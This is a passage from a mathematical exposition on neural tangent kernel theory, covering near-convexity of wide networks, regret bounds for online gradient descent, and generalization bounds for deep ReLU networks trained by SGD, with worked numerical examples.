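In the linearised network, a gradient step on email $x$ changes the score of another email $x'$ by $-\eta\,\ell'\,K(x,x')$, where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of $x$. The kernel $K$ measures how strongly training on one email affects the score of another. The kernel is an average over random units, so it hardly depends on the random draw when $m$ is large. Jacot and colleagues proved for networks of any depth that, as the widths go to infinity, the kernel converges to a fixed function and stays constant during training.

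### Why curvature shrinks with width

A constant kernel means that the network is linear in its weights. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, prove that the two are equivalent and explain the effect through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In the one-layer network with a single number $x$ as input, each weight affects only its own unit, so the Hessian is diagonal with entries

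$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,a_r\,\sigma''(w^{(r)}x)\,x^2.$$

The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry, which here is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The entries of the gradient are also of order $1/\sqrt m$, but its length is the square root of a sum of $m$ squares, which is of order 1. So as the network gets wider, the curvature goes to zero while the gradient's length stays of order 1.

During training, each weight of a wide network moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, but the vector of all weights moves a distance of order 1. It must move that far because the gradient has bounded length and the score must change by a fixed amount to fit the labels. Liu and colleagues therefore reject the usual explanation of why the loss is nearly convex, which is that the weights barely move.

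They also show that the kernel does not stay constant over the same movement of the weights if the network ends in a non-linear function, such as one that turns the score into a probability. The curvature of that last function adds a term to the Hessian that does not shrink with $m$. We can avoid this by linearising only the score and treating the last function as part of the loss, as the logistic loss already does. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, do the same for classification with many classes.

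For deep networks with smooth activations and a linear output layer, Liu and colleagues bound the Hessian by order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, in a ball of any fixed radius around the random starting weights. The width of the narrowest hidden layer is $m$. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (2022) reports experiments at widths from 2 to 4,096 in which the Hessian shrank at close to this rate.

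### The near-convexity error

A loss $f$ is $\varepsilon$-nearly convex on a convex set $W$ if

$$f(w)-f(u)\le\langle\nabla f(w),\,w-u\rangle+\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }w,u\text{ in }W.$$

Chen and colleagues compute $\varepsilon$ for the one-layer network under three assumptions. Inputs have length 1. The slope $\sigma'$ is at most $C$ in absolute value and changes by at most $C$ times the change in its argument. The loss $\ell$ is convex in the score and changes by at most $L$ times the change in the score. Here $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, not the smoothness constant of the stability bounds. For the activation $\tanh$ and the logistic loss, we can take $C=L=1$.

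The gradients of the score at two points $w$ and $u$ differ by

$$\|\nabla h(w;x)-\nabla h(u;x)\|=\left(\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\big(\sigma'(\langle w^{(r)},x\rangle)-\sigma'(\langle u^{(r)},x\rangle)\big)^2\right)^{1/2}\le\frac C{\sqrt m}\,\|w-u\|.$$

Integrating along the line from $w$ to $u$ limits the distance between the score and its linear approximation:

$$\big|h(u;x)-h(w;x)-\langle\nabla h(w;x),u-w\rangle\big|\le\frac{C}{2\sqrt m}\,\|w-u\|^2.$$

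Now use the convexity of $\ell$ in the score. The loss at $u$ is at least the loss at $w$ plus $\ell'$ times the change in score. Replacing that change by its linear approximation gives the usual gradient inequality, with an error of at most $L$ times the bound above. In a ball of radius $R$ any two points are at most $2R$ apart, so

$$\varepsilon=L\cdot\frac{C}{2\sqrt m}\,(2R)^2=\frac{2CLR^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

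With $C=L=R=1$ and $m=40{,}000$, this is 0.01. Moving a distance of 1 from the starting weights can change a score by up to 1, and at most 0.0025 of that change is non-linear.

This calculation does not use the randomness of the starting weights. For the one-layer network with a smooth activation, the same bound holds in a ball of radius $R$ around any weights. The randomness matters later because it affects which functions the ball contains.

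### Regret with a nearly convex loss

Let $W$ be the ball of radius $R$ around $w_1$, and run online gradient descent with projection onto $W$. Near-convexity replaces the one line of the regret proof that uses convexity with

$$f_t(w_t)-f_t(u)\le\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle+\varepsilon.$$

Every other line stays as it was. Summing over the rounds adds exactly $\varepsilon T$ to the bound:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}2+\varepsilon T.$$

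The model that outputs $ab$ shows that a term proportional to $T$ is unavoidable in general. Its loss is nearly convex for some $\varepsilon$ in any ball around $(0,0)$, but gradient descent started at the centre incurs the same loss in every round.

The gradient of the score has length at most $C$, so the loss has $G=CL$. Chen and colleagues use the decreasing steps $\eta_t=2R/(CL\sqrt t)$, for which the bound $\frac32BG\sqrt T$ on a set of diameter $B=2R$ gives

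$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)\le3CLR\sqrt T+\frac{2CLR^2}{\sqrt m}\,T\quad\text{for every }u\text{ in the ball.}$$

With $C=L=1$, $T=10{,}000$, $R=1$ and $m=40{,}000$, this comes to $0.03+0.01=0.04$ per round. If $T$ is known in advance, a fixed step size lowers the first term to 0.01.

The conversion to population loss works as for convex losses. One pass of projected SGD over $n$ independent examples, with a randomly drawn iterate as output, satisfies

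$$\mathbb E\,F(w_I)\le F(u)+\frac{CLR}{\sqrt n}+\frac{2CLR^2}{\sqrt m}$$

for the best fixed step, which is an excess of at most 0.02 in the example.

The argument is not specific to gradient descent. After each round, one can hand any online convex algorithm the linear loss

$$\tilde f_t(v)=f_t(w_t)+\langle g_t,v-w_t\rangle$$

instead of the true one. The two losses agree at $w_t$, and near-convexity ensures that $\tilde f_t(u)\le f_t(u)+\varepsilon$. The algorithm's regret on the true losses is therefore at most its regret on the linear ones plus $\varepsilon T$. This covers mirror descent and AdaGrad, among others. For gradient descent the substitution changes nothing, since both losses have the same gradient at $w_t$.

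Gao, Cai and colleagues had already used near-convexity this way in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019). In adversarial training, an attack algorithm alters each training input to fool the current network, which then trains on the altered inputs. The resulting loss may not even be continuous in the weights. Gao et al. treat the attack as the opponent in the online game, and the regret bound holds even if the opponent reacts to $w_t$.

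### The choice of radius

A larger ball contains better comparators, but the first term of the regret bound grows in proportion to $R$ and the second in proportion to $R^2$. Cao and Gu describe a similar trade-off for deep networks.

In the one-layer network, all scores start at zero and each score's gradient has length at most $C$, so no network in the ball gives any email a score larger than $CR$ in absolute value. Every comparator's logistic loss is therefore at least $\ln(1+e^{-CR})$ on every email. The table uses $C=L=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, and its last column assumes that some network in the ball reaches this lowest loss.

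| $R$ | Lowest possible loss in the ball | $3R/\sqrt T$ | $2R^2/\sqrt m$ at $m=40{,}000$ | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The guarantee for $R=10$ is useless at this width, because the untrained network has a loss of 0.69. At width $m$ that guarantee is $0.3+200/\sqrt m$ plus the comparator's loss. Bringing the near-convexity term, $200/\sqrt m$, back down to 0.01 takes 400 million units, because the necessary width grows like $R^4$. With a dictionary of 50,000 words, that network would have 20 trillion weights, compared with 2 billion for $R=1$. The first term does not depend on $m$, so at $T=10{,}000$ even an infinitely wide network has a guarantee of at best 0.14 for $R=3$ and 0.30 for $R=10$.

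### What the projection is for

Projection keeps the weights within distance $R$ of $w_1$. Without it, the proof does not guarantee that they stay where $\varepsilon$ is small. With $R=1$ and a fixed step size of 0.01, 10,000 steps of length up to 0.01 could in principle move the weights a distance of 100. In a ball of that radius, the near-convexity bound at $m=40{,}000$ is 100 per round.

A proof can sometimes control the distance from the starting weights without projection. Gao and colleagues need projection for deep networks but not for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. Cao and Gu's theorem covers SGD without projection for deep networks.

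When the labels are certain, however, the logistic loss and its many-class version, cross-entropy, have no finite minimiser, so long training on a fixed dataset drives the scores to infinity and the weights out of the near-linear region. Plenk and colleagues prove that two remedies work for training with infinitesimally small steps. One is a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights, which acts as a soft form of projection. The other is label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability and so makes the best scores finite. With either one, the network stays within order $1/\sqrt m$ of its linearised version throughout training, up to logarithmic factors.

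### Which functions the ball contains

So far the comparator is another network in the ball. A guarantee against functions defined without reference to the network needs a third step, which shows that some network in the ball comes close to them. For the one-layer network, Chen and colleagues take functions of the form

$$g(x)=\mathbb E_v\big[\langle c(v),x\rangle\,\sigma'(\langle v,x\rangle)\big],\qquad\|c(v)\|\le R,$$

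where $v$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The function $c$ assigns a direction to every possible hidden unit $v$.

The starting weights are themselves Gaussian draws, so a network can imitate this expectation by an average. Take a pair of units that start at the same vector $v$ with opposite signs. Move the weights of the unit with sign $+1$ by $c(v)/\sqrt m$ and those of the other by $-c(v)/\sqrt m$. Each of the $m$ units moves by at most $R/\sqrt m$, so the whole vector moves by at most $R$ and stays in the ball. The linear part of the new network's score is the average of $\langle c(v),x\rangle\sigma'(\langle v,x\rangle)$ over the $m/2$ draws. Its loss exceeds that of $g$ on every input of length 1 by at most

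$$\frac{CLR^2}{2\sqrt m}+\frac{CLR}{\sqrt m}\left(2\sqrt{2p}+2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the starting weights, where $p$ is the number of input coordinates. The first term comes from the curvature of the network and the second from replacing an expectation with an average.

The second term can be the largest in the bound. With $R=1$, $m=40{,}000$, $\delta=0.01$ and only 100 input coordinates, the excess is 0.165 per round, four times the regret bound. The factor $\sqrt p$ appears because the comparator must match $g$ on every possible input at once when an opponent picks the inputs. For random inputs, it only needs to match $g$ on average. The average over $m/2$ draws has a standard deviation of at most $CR\sqrt{2/m}$ at any fixed $x$, so the comparator's expected excess population loss is at most about 0.01 in the same example, whatever $p$ is.

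With large enough $R$, functions of this form approximate every function in the space that the tangent kernel generates. But Gao and colleagues note that the necessary $R$ is in general exponential in the input dimension, and they regard such results as only qualitative guidance.

### Deep ReLU networks

Most practical networks use the ReLU activation $\sigma(s)=\max(s,0)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no constant $C$ limits how fast the slope changes. The calculation above therefore fails, but the argument can be repaired because moving the weights slightly changes the slope of only a few units.

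For one input and one hidden layer, a rough count shows how few. The $m$ units start with random scores $\langle w_1^{(r)},x\rangle$, and the $k$ scores closest to zero have sizes of order $1/m,2/m,\dots,k/m$. Pushing all of them across zero takes a squared distance of order $k^3/m^2$, so a move of length $R$ can flip at most order $(Rm)^{2/3}$ units. Each flip changes the gradient by $1/\sqrt m$ in that unit's part. The gradient as a whole changes by at most order

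$$\sqrt{\frac{(Rm)^{2/3}}m}=R^{1/3}m^{-1/6},$$

and the near-convexity error is of order $R^{4/3}m^{-1/6}$. Halving it takes 64 times the width, compared with four times for a smooth activation.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence on $m$ for ReLU networks with $H$ trainable layers, all initialized with Gaussian weights. The random start is essential here because badly chosen weights could put every unit's input so close to zero that a small change in the weights would switch the unit on or off.

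They measure the richness of the comparators by the interpolation dimension. It is at least $k$ if, for any $k$ inputs at least $\gamma$ apart and any labels between $-1$ and $1$, some network in the ball fits the labels as closely as one likes. For a single output, the average regret against such a class of networks is at most of order

$$\frac{k^3LH}{\gamma\sqrt T}+\frac{k^4LH^{5/2}}{\gamma^{4/3}m^{1/6}},$$

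up to logarithms. For fixed $k$, $H$ and $\gamma$, both terms become as small as one likes with enough rounds and enough width.

The theorem's sufficient width is at least of order $p^{3/2}k^{36}H^{18}/\gamma^8$. For a class that can fit any ten inputs, $k^{36}$ alone is $10^{36}$. At such widths the second term is at most of order $L/k^2$, so the first term is the main obstacle to a small bound. The first term contains the factor $k^3=1{,}000$ and falls below 1 only after more than a million rounds, even with every other factor set to 1. The theorem establishes that regret per round can vanish for deep networks, but its numbers are far from those of any real training run.

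*Regret Guarantees for Online Deep Control* (2023) applies this method without random data. A network controls a physical system whose disturbances an opponent may choose. The network picks each control from the past disturbances, and the regret bound compares it with the best fixed network over all episodes.

### Regret bounds that do not need width

Some non-convex losses allow low regret without an $\varepsilon T$ term. A loss is hidden-convex if it becomes convex after a change of variables. For example, when $w>0$, $|w^2-1|$ is not convex in $w$ but is convex in $s=w^2$. *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (2026) proves that online gradient descent run directly on such losses has regret of order $\sqrt T$ if the change of variables meets certain geometric and smoothness conditions. When the geometric condition fails, online gradient descent has regret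 proportional to $T$ on some smooth examples, even with steps of order $1/\sqrt T$.

Linearisation does not work for networks whose units output only the sign of their score, because their tangent features are zero almost everywhere. For such networks of depth $H$, *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt T/\gamma^{O(H)}$, up to logarithms, when every unit's score stays at least $\gamma$ away from zero. The bound does not require the loss to be nearly convex, but it grows exponentially with depth.

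## A generalization bound for deep ReLU networks trained by SGD

A wide network has low regret close to its starting weights, and one pass over fresh examples turns low regret into low error on new data. Cao and Gu combined these two results for ReLU networks of any depth, training every layer by SGD without projection. Their theorem bounds the classification error, the probability that the network mislabels a new example.

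### The algorithm and the reference class

The network has $H$ weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_H$, which together form $w$, and $m$ units in each hidden layer. Its score for an input $x$ of length 1 is

$$h(w;x)=\sqrt m\;W_H\,\sigma\big(W_{H-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, applied to each coordinate. Labels are $\pm1$, and the loss is the logistic loss $f(w;z)=\ell(y\,h(w;x))$ with $\ell(s)=\ln(1+e^{-s})$. The algorithm has three steps:

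1. Draw the entries of $W_1,\dots,W_{H-1}$ independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2/m$, and those of $W_H$ with variance $1/m$.
2. For $t=1,\dots,n$, take a fresh example $z_t$ and set $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla f(w_t;z_t)$.
3. Return one of $w_1,\dots,w_n$, drawn uniformly at random.

A ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero, and the variance $2/m$ compensates for this, so the output of each hidden layer has length about 1 at initialization. The factor $\sqrt m$ then makes the untrained network's scores of order 1.

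The one-layer network of the previous section had weights of order 1 and a factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front. Here the weights themselves are of order $1/\sqrt m$, so a distance of $R$ in the previous section corresponds to $R/\sqrt m$ in this one, and a gradient of length 1 corresponds to one of length $\sqrt m$.

The reference class $\mathcal G_R$ consists of linear functions of the neural tangent features $\phi(x)=\nabla_wh(w_1;x)$:

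$$g(x)=h(w_1;x)+\langle\phi(x),v\rangle,$$

where the part of $v$ that belongs to each layer has length at most $R/\sqrt m$. Each $g$ adds a linear correction to the score of the untrained network. Finding the $g$ with the lowest training loss is a convex problem, and one can solve it without training the network.

### The theorem

Let $\mathrm{err}(w)$ be the classification error of the network with weights $w$. Suppose that $m$ is at least of order $n^7\ln(1/\delta)$ times a polynomial in $R$ and $H$, and that $\eta$ is a small constant times $R/(m\sqrt n)$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

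$$\mathbb E_I\,\mathrm{err}(w_I)\le\min_{g\in\mathcal G_R}\frac4n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(y_i\,g(x_i)\big)+O\left(\frac{HR}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right).$$

The expectation is only over the draw of the index $I$. Cao and Gu state that the probability is over the initial weights, but their proof uses an inequality that can fail for an unlucky draw of the training data, so the probability $1-\delta$ is over that draw too.

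The first term is a training loss on the same $n$ examples that SGD uses. As in the convex case, a reference function that memorises these examples does not make the bound misleading, because fitting random labels requires an $R$ so large that $HR/\sqrt n$ is no longer small.

### The proof

The previous section's count of switching units extends to deep networks: if each layer's weights move by at most $\omega$ from their starting values, at most order $H\omega^{2/3}m$ units per layer switch on or off. Cao and Gu use this to show that, with high probability over the starting weights, the network is nearly linear on all $n$ training inputs at once. For any two weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ in this region,

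$$\big|h(w';x_i)-h(w;x_i)-\langle\nabla h(w;x_i),w'-w\rangle\big|\le O\big(\omega^{1/3}H^2\sqrt{m\ln m}\big)\sum_{l<H}\|W'_l-W_l\|.$$

Each distance in the sum is at most $2\omega$, so the error is of order $H^3\omega^{4/3}\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors. As before, this makes the loss $\varepsilon$-nearly convex in the weights, with $\varepsilon$ of the same order.

Now take any comparator $u$ whose layers all lie within $R/\sqrt m$ of their starting values. Its squared distance from $w_1$ is at most $HR^2/m$. The gradient of the loss has length of order $\sqrt m$ in each layer, so its squared length is of order $Hm$. The regret argument then gives

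$$\sum_{t=1}^nf(w_t;z_t)\le\sum_{t=1}^nf(u;z_t)+\frac{HR^2}{2\eta m}+O(\eta Hmn)+\varepsilon n.$$

With the step size in the theorem and $\varepsilon$ of order $HR/\sqrt n$, the last three terms add up to at most $3\varepsilon n$. The inequality holds simultaneously for every such $u$, so $u$ may depend on the data.

The next step replaces the learner's loss with its number of mistakes. A wrong prediction has a logistic loss of at least $\ln2$, so the number of mistakes is at most $1/\ln2\approx1.44$ times the total loss. Cao and Gu use the factor 4, which explains the 4 in the theorem. Each prediction adds 0 or 1 to the number of mistakes, whereas the logistic loss is unbounded, so the martingale inequality of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues applies directly to the mistakes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error of a randomly drawn iterate exceeds the fraction of wrong predictions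 during the run by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. For the $n=60{,}000$ training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this difference is at most 0.012 at $\delta=0.01$.

The comparator so far is a network, so to compare with the reference class $\mathcal G_R$ instead, Cao and Gu replace the score of $u$ with its linearisation $h(w_1;x)+\langle\phi(x),u-w_1\rangle$, which belongs to $\mathcal G_R$. With $\omega=R/\sqrt m$, near-linearity limits the change in each score to order $H^3R^{4/3}m^{-1/6}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is below $HR/\sqrt n$ once $m$ exceeds order $R^2H^{12}n^3$.

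The theorem does not specify the constant in front of $HR/\sqrt n$. In the proof it is at least $12/\sqrt{2\nu}$ for some small constant $\nu$. Even if $\nu$ could be as large as $\frac12$, the term would be 0.24 for a five-layer network with $R=1$ and 60,000 examples, about half the error of random guessing.

### Why the width cancels

The step size $R/(m\sqrt n)$ shrinks as the network gets wider, which looks unlike anything in the convex theory. It is nevertheless the textbook step $D/(G\sqrt n)$. Up to constants,

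$$D=\frac{\sqrt H\,R}{\sqrt m},\qquad G=\sqrt{Hm},\qquad \frac D{G\sqrt n}=\frac R{m\sqrt n},\qquad \frac{DG}{\sqrt n}=\frac{HR}{\sqrt n}.$$

Making the network 100 times wider makes the gradients ten times longer. A weight change one tenth as long then produces the same change in score, so the comparator is ten times closer to the initialization. The excess depends only on the product $DG$, so it stays the same even though the number of weights grows by a factor of about 10,000.

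This explains why the bound can hold for a network with far more weights than examples. The cancellation also requires that the $R$ needed to fit the data does not grow with $m$. This condition holds for a fixed dataset because the tangent kernel converges as the width grows, and the limiting kernel determines $R$.

### Where the width condition comes from

Although the width cancels in the bound, the proof works only for extremely wide networks. Without projection, it must show that the iterates stay where the network is nearly linear. Cao and Gu add up the lengths of all $n$ steps, as if they all pointed in the same direction:

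$$n\cdot\eta\cdot O(\sqrt m)=O\left(\frac{R\sqrt n}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

This is $\sqrt n$ times the comparator's radius, or 245 times for 60,000 examples. Leaving out depth and logarithms, the near-convexity error in a region of this size is $(R\sqrt n)^{4/3}m^{-1/6}$. It has to be at most $R/\sqrt n$, so

$$m^{1/6}\ge R^{1/3}n^{7/6},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m\ge R^2n^7.$$

For $n=60{,}000$, $n^7$ is about $2.8\times10^{33}$. A matrix between two hidden layers of that width would have about $10^{67}$ entries. The proof's dependence on depth is of order $H^{42}$, which adds another 29 orders of magnitude for a five-layer network.

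These widths are sufficient for the proof, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Projecting each layer onto the ball of radius $R/\sqrt m$ would remove the factor $\sqrt n$ from the distance, and the same calculation would require only $m\ge R^2n^3$. For 60,000 examples, that is still about $2\times10^{14}$ units per layer.

### Removing the sample size from the width

*How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) reduced the sufficient width to order $R^8H^{22}$, up to factors logarithmic in $n$ and $1/\delta$. Its proof uses the fact that the slope of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss, $|\ell'(s)|\le\ell(s)$, which the earlier proof does not use. An error in the score therefore has little effect when the loss is small.

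Let $\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}$ be the largest error of the linear approximation to the score. The proof uses this approximation twice, once at $w_t$ and once to replace the comparator $u$ by its linearisation $g$. Together with the bound on the slope, this gives

$$(1-2\varepsilon_{\text{lin}})\,f(w_t;z_t)-\ell\big(y_t\,g(x_t)\big)\le\langle\nabla f(w_t;z_t),w_t-u\rangle.$$

In the proof by Cao and Gu, the approximation error adds a fixed $\varepsilon$ to every round, so it must be as small as the excess they want to prove. Here the approximation error only rescales the learner's loss, so $\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}=\frac18$ is small enough. This value multiplies the learner's loss on the left side by $\frac34$, which makes the final bound larger by a constant factor.

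The same inequality also keeps the iterates close to the start. Losses are never negative, so summing over the rounds gives, with $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ for the lowest training loss in $\mathcal G_R$,

$$\|w_t-u\|^2\le\|w_1-u\|^2+2\eta n\,\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}.$$

With a suitable step size, the iterates stay within order $\sqrt H\,R/\sqrt m$ of the initialization, and the proof of this doesn't require summing the step lengths. The approximation error in this region is of order $R^{4/3}H^{11/3}m^{-1/6}$, so keeping it at most $\frac18$ requires a width $m$ of order at least $R^8H^{22}$.

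The resulting theorem is

$$\mathbb E_I\,\mathrm{err}(w_I)\le24\,\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}+\frac{8H^2R^2}n+\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}n.$$

The factor 24 makes this bound useful only when the reference class fits the data almost perfectly. The bound guarantees an error below one half only if $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}<1/48\approx0.02$, whereas the factor 4 in the earlier theorem allows values up to 0.125. The step size also depends on $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$, which one would have to estimate before training.

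The width now grows with the data only through logarithms, but it is still large. For $R=1$, $H^{22}$ is about 4 million for two layers and $2.4\times10^{15}$ for five. Increasing $R$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the width by $10^8$.

How large $R$ must be depends on the data. If we assume only that inputs with different labels are at least some fixed distance apart, Chen, Cao and colleagues can guarantee a small reference loss only with $R$ of order $n^{3/2}$. The sufficient width is then of order $n^{12}$, and the error bound is useless because $R^2/n$ is of order $n^2$. They point out that this is unavoidable, since randomly labelled data also satisfy the assumption. When the tangent features separate the classes with a fixed margin, $R$ needs to grow only logarithmically, as Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky had shown for networks with one hidden layer.

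### An earlier argument through the last layer

Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, had already used online learning to analyse deep networks, but with a smaller reference class than Cao and Gu's. It contains the functions obtained by fixing the random hidden layers and choosing only the weights of the last layer. The conjugate kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their last hidden layers' outputs, divided by the width, in the infinite-width limit. These outputs are also the tangent features of the last layer, so Cao and Gu's reference class uses them along with the tangent features of all other layers.

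If SGD trained only the last layer, the loss would be convex and the ordinary regret bound would apply. Daniely trains all layers with SGD, so the outputs of the hidden layers change during the run. The loss at each step is still convex in the last layer's weights, and the regret bound holds even though the losses depend on that layer's earlier weights. The comparator's loss must also stay low while the hidden layers change, and Daniely proves this by showing that the hidden layers change very slowly in a wide network.

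A function of norm $M$ in the kernel's space corresponds to last-layer weights of length $M/\sqrt m$, and the gradients have length at most $C\sqrt m$, where $C$ depends on the architecture. The width $m$ again cancels in the textbook bound $DG/\sqrt n$, so the excess loss after $n$ fresh examples is of order $MC/\sqrt n$. With the best step size, a width of order $M^2n^2$, up to logarithms, is sufficient in Daniely's theorem. For $M=1$ and 60,000 examples, this is about 4 billion units, far fewer than $n^7$.

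But $C$ grows exponentially with depth. For ReLU networks it includes a factor of $\sqrt{32}$ per layer, which multiplies to about 5,800 at depth five. The corresponding factor in Cao and Gu's bound is $H=5$. Daniely's theorem also guarantees only that some iterate of the run is good, and doesn't identify which one.

The theorem implies that SGD learns polynomials of any fixed degree with moderate coefficients in polynomial time. Daniely also estimated how much of what a network can represent such guarantees miss. With $m$ inputs, one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and a fixed target accuracy, the largest class the theorem covers takes on the order of $m^{1/3}$ examples to learn. Learning every function the network can represent would take on the order of $m^2$. For $m=1{,}000{,}000$, $m^{1/3}$ is 100 and $m^2$ is $10^{12}$.

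### The kernel form of the bound

We can use linear algebra to find how large $R$ must be for the reference class to fit a given training set. Let $\Theta$ be the $n\times n$ matrix whose entries are the limits of $\langle\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\rangle/m$ as the width goes to infinity. This matrix is the tangent kernel on the training inputs, and it is invertible if no two inputs are parallel.

Suppose the correction $\langle\phi(x_i),v\rangle$ should equal a target $s_i$ for every $i$. These are $n$ linear equations for a much larger number of unknowns. For a very wide network, the shortest solution has length

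$$\|v\|=\frac{\sqrt{s^\top\Theta^{-1}s}}{\sqrt m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\sqrt{s^\top\Theta^{-1}s}$$

is enough. Cao and Gu choose targets $s_i=b\,y_i$, with $b$ large enough to bring the loss on every example down to $1/\sqrt n$. For 60,000 examples this takes a score of 5.5 on the correct side, plus an allowance for the scores of the untrained network. Their theorem then gives

$$\mathbb E_I\,\mathrm{err}(w_I)\le\widetilde O\left(H\sqrt{\frac{y^\top\Theta^{-1}y}n}\right)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right),$$

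where $\widetilde O$ hides logarithmic factors, including $b$. The required width now also depends on the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta$, in a way that they do not specify.

If $\Theta$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and orthonormal eigenvectors $q_j$, then

$$y^\top\Theta^{-1}y=\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{(q_j^\top y)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues make this sum small. Random labels have components of similar size along all eigenvectors, so the small eigenvalues make the sum large. If the labels come from a fixed function with finite norm in the kernel's space, the sum stays bounded as $n$ grows and the generalization bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

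### A similar bound without regret

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, had derived a bound of this kind for a different algorithm. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training changes only the weights of that layer. Full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss runs until the training loss is nearly zero. If $m$ is at least a certain polynomial in $n$, $1/\delta$ and $1/\lambda_0$, the final network satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

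$$\mathrm{err}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top K^{-1}y}n}+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/(\lambda_0\delta))}n}\right),\qquad K_{ij}=\langle x_i,x_j\rangle\,\frac{\pi-\arccos\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}{2\pi}.$$

Here $K$ is the tangent kernel of the hidden layer, and $\lambda_0$ is its smallest eigenvalue.

Their proof first shows that gradient descent ends at a distance of about $B=\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$ from its starting weights. It then shows that the class of all networks within that distance has Rademacher complexity of about $B/\sqrt{2n}$. This complexity measures how well the best network in the class can match random signs on the training inputs. By a standard theorem, the population loss of every network in the class exceeds its training loss by at most about twice the complexity. The trained network's training loss is almost zero, so its population loss is at most about twice the complexity, which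 gives the bound.

The result covers the last iterate after many passes over the data, which the regret argument cannot. It is consistent with the examples in which full-batch gradient descent overfits a convex problem, because a wide network near its starting weights behaves like a linear predictor of bounded norm, and the training and population losses of such predictors stay close.

If the labels are a linear function $\langle\beta,x\rangle$ of the input $x$, Arora and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}\le3\|\beta\|$. With $\|\beta\|=10$ and 10,000 examples, the main term is at most 0.42 for any loss that changes no faster than the score. For emails that share no words with one another, $K$ is half the identity matrix, so the main term is 2 for every choice of $\pm1$ labels, which makes the bound useless.

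Cao and Gu describe their kernel bound as sharper than that of Arora and colleagues. Training the second layer as well adds a positive semidefinite matrix to $K$, so the quadratic form in the labels cannot increase. But their bound also has the factor $H$ and logarithmic factors, which the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound does not have. For realistic sample sizes, these factors may cancel the advantage.

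The table lists the four guarantees. Daniely's is for the population loss of some iterate, and the others are for classification error. The width column shows only how the width depends on $n$, up to logarithms.

| Result | Hidden layers | Training | Main terms | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely | one to about the logarithm of the input dimension | SGD on fresh examples | best loss in the class $+\,MC/\sqrt n$ | $n^2$ |
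| Arora and colleagues | one | full-batch, to near-zero training loss | $\sqrt{2y^\top K^{-1}y/n}$ | polynomial |
| Cao and Gu | any number | one-pass SGD | $4\,\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}+HR/\sqrt n$ | $n^7$ |
| Chen, Cao and colleagues | any number | one-pass SGD | $24\,\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}+H^2R^2/n$ | logarithmic |

### What the bounds give on real data

Arora and colleagues computed their main term, $\sqrt{2y^\top K^{-1}y/n}$, for pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. They replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones and trained a network to convergence each time. The test error and the main term rose almost in parallel.

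The eigenvectors also explain why networks take longer to fit random labels. In a wide network the distance between the scores and the labels after $k$ steps is close to

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^n(1-\eta\lambda_j)^{2k}(q_j^\top y)^2},$$

with the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $K$. The part of the labels along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue disappears quickly. On both datasets, the true labels had most of their weight on the top eigenvectors, while random labels had nearly equal weight on all of them.

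Cao and Gu tested their bounds with a five-layer network that distinguishes the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST. They computed the lowest reference loss for several values of $R$ and $m$ by solving the convex problem with projected SGD, and the loss fell as $R$ grew. They also computed $\sqrt{y^\top\Theta^{-1}y/n}$ after flipping a share of the labels. This quantity increased with the share flipped and could exceed 1 when they flipped half the labels, making them purely random.

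They conclude that the bounds are informative on real data, but they computed only the first term of each bound. For the kernel form, they omitted the factor $H=5$ and the logarithmic factors. For the main theorem, they omitted the term $HR/\sqrt n$. MNIST has about 12,000 training images of these two digits, so this term is $0.046R$ before its constant. At $R=10$ it is 0.46, close to the error of guessing. The width condition $n^7$ would require about $4\times10^{28}$ units per layer.

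## Better rates when the network can fit the data with a margin

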